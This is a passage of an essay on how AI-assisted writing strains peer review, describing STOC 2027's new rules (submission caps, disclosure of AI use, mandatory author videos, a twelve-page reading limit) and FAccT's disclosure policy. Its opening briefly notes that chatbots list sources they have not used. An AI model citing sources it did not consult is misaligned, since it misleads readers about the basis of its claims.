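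Authors have long cited work they haven't read. An unread reference makes a paper look better grounded, and few readers will follow it up. Having their names on the first page evidently hasn't been enough to stop authors from doing this. A chatbot does the same thing when it lists sources it hasn't used.

### How one conference changed its test

Evaluators in theoretical computer science have already changed their rules because papers have become easier to write. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. Its programme committee warned that AI had made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without its authors understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee expected more mediocre papers, and talks by authors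 who couldn't answer basic questions.

It also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. The committee has 99 members, so even if only one member read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read, compared with about eight if there were 800 papers. STOC's committee says that the machine learning conference ICLR has 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

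Volume is the clearest difference between AI and human bluffers. If evaluators receive N papers, the number that are wrong but accepted is

N(1 − p)b

Suppose 20% of papers contain a serious error and reviewers miss 10% of those. With 800 papers, 16 flawed papers get through. If submissions rise to 1,665 and the extra work makes reviewers miss 20%, about 67 get through. That is more than four times as many, although the average paper is no worse and no author is more deceptive.

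STOC's new rules shift some of the burden back to authors. Each person may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and every submission is public. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work and submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

The most unusual rule requires at least one author to explain the paper in a video. Under STOC's instructions, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. The author must be visible and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. Production quality doesn't count, so a plain recording of a video call is fine. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

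The committee has in effect stopped treating a well-written paper as evidence that its authors understand it, and asks for a video, which is still hard to fake. The video doesn't test whether a proof is correct. Authors may not use it to fix an error or supply a missing step, and a correct proof could fail if nobody on the team can explain it. That may be the right choice for a conference where people come to learn from each other, but a proof checker would be more useful to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

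In the Dr Fox lecture, a confident speaker with a prepared script satisfied 55 educated people for an hour. This suggests that an author could satisfy the committee by rehearsing an explanation that an AI had written. A recording is easier to prepare for than an oral exam because nobody can interrupt with a question. The committee's best protection is that its reviewers are specialists. Dr Fox's audience knew little game theory, and Eriksson's equation did not impress people with technical training.

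STOC's call for papers sets no length limit, but the committee commits to reading only the first twelve pages after the title page and may choose whether to read further. It will give substantial weight to clear writing and may reject an unclear paper without a full review. These rules protect reviewers' time and should discourage padding, but they also make the opening pages more important, and AI can help polish those. The committee calls all the rules experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027.

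FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has also given up trying to keep AI out of the writing. It banned text generated by language models from its 2026 papers, but for 2027 authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). Like STOC's use of named authors, this rule relies on people having something to lose when a paper turns out to be wrong. Disclosure alone won't help a reviewer find the mistake. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could usually recognise ChatGPT's answers but still missed errors in them.
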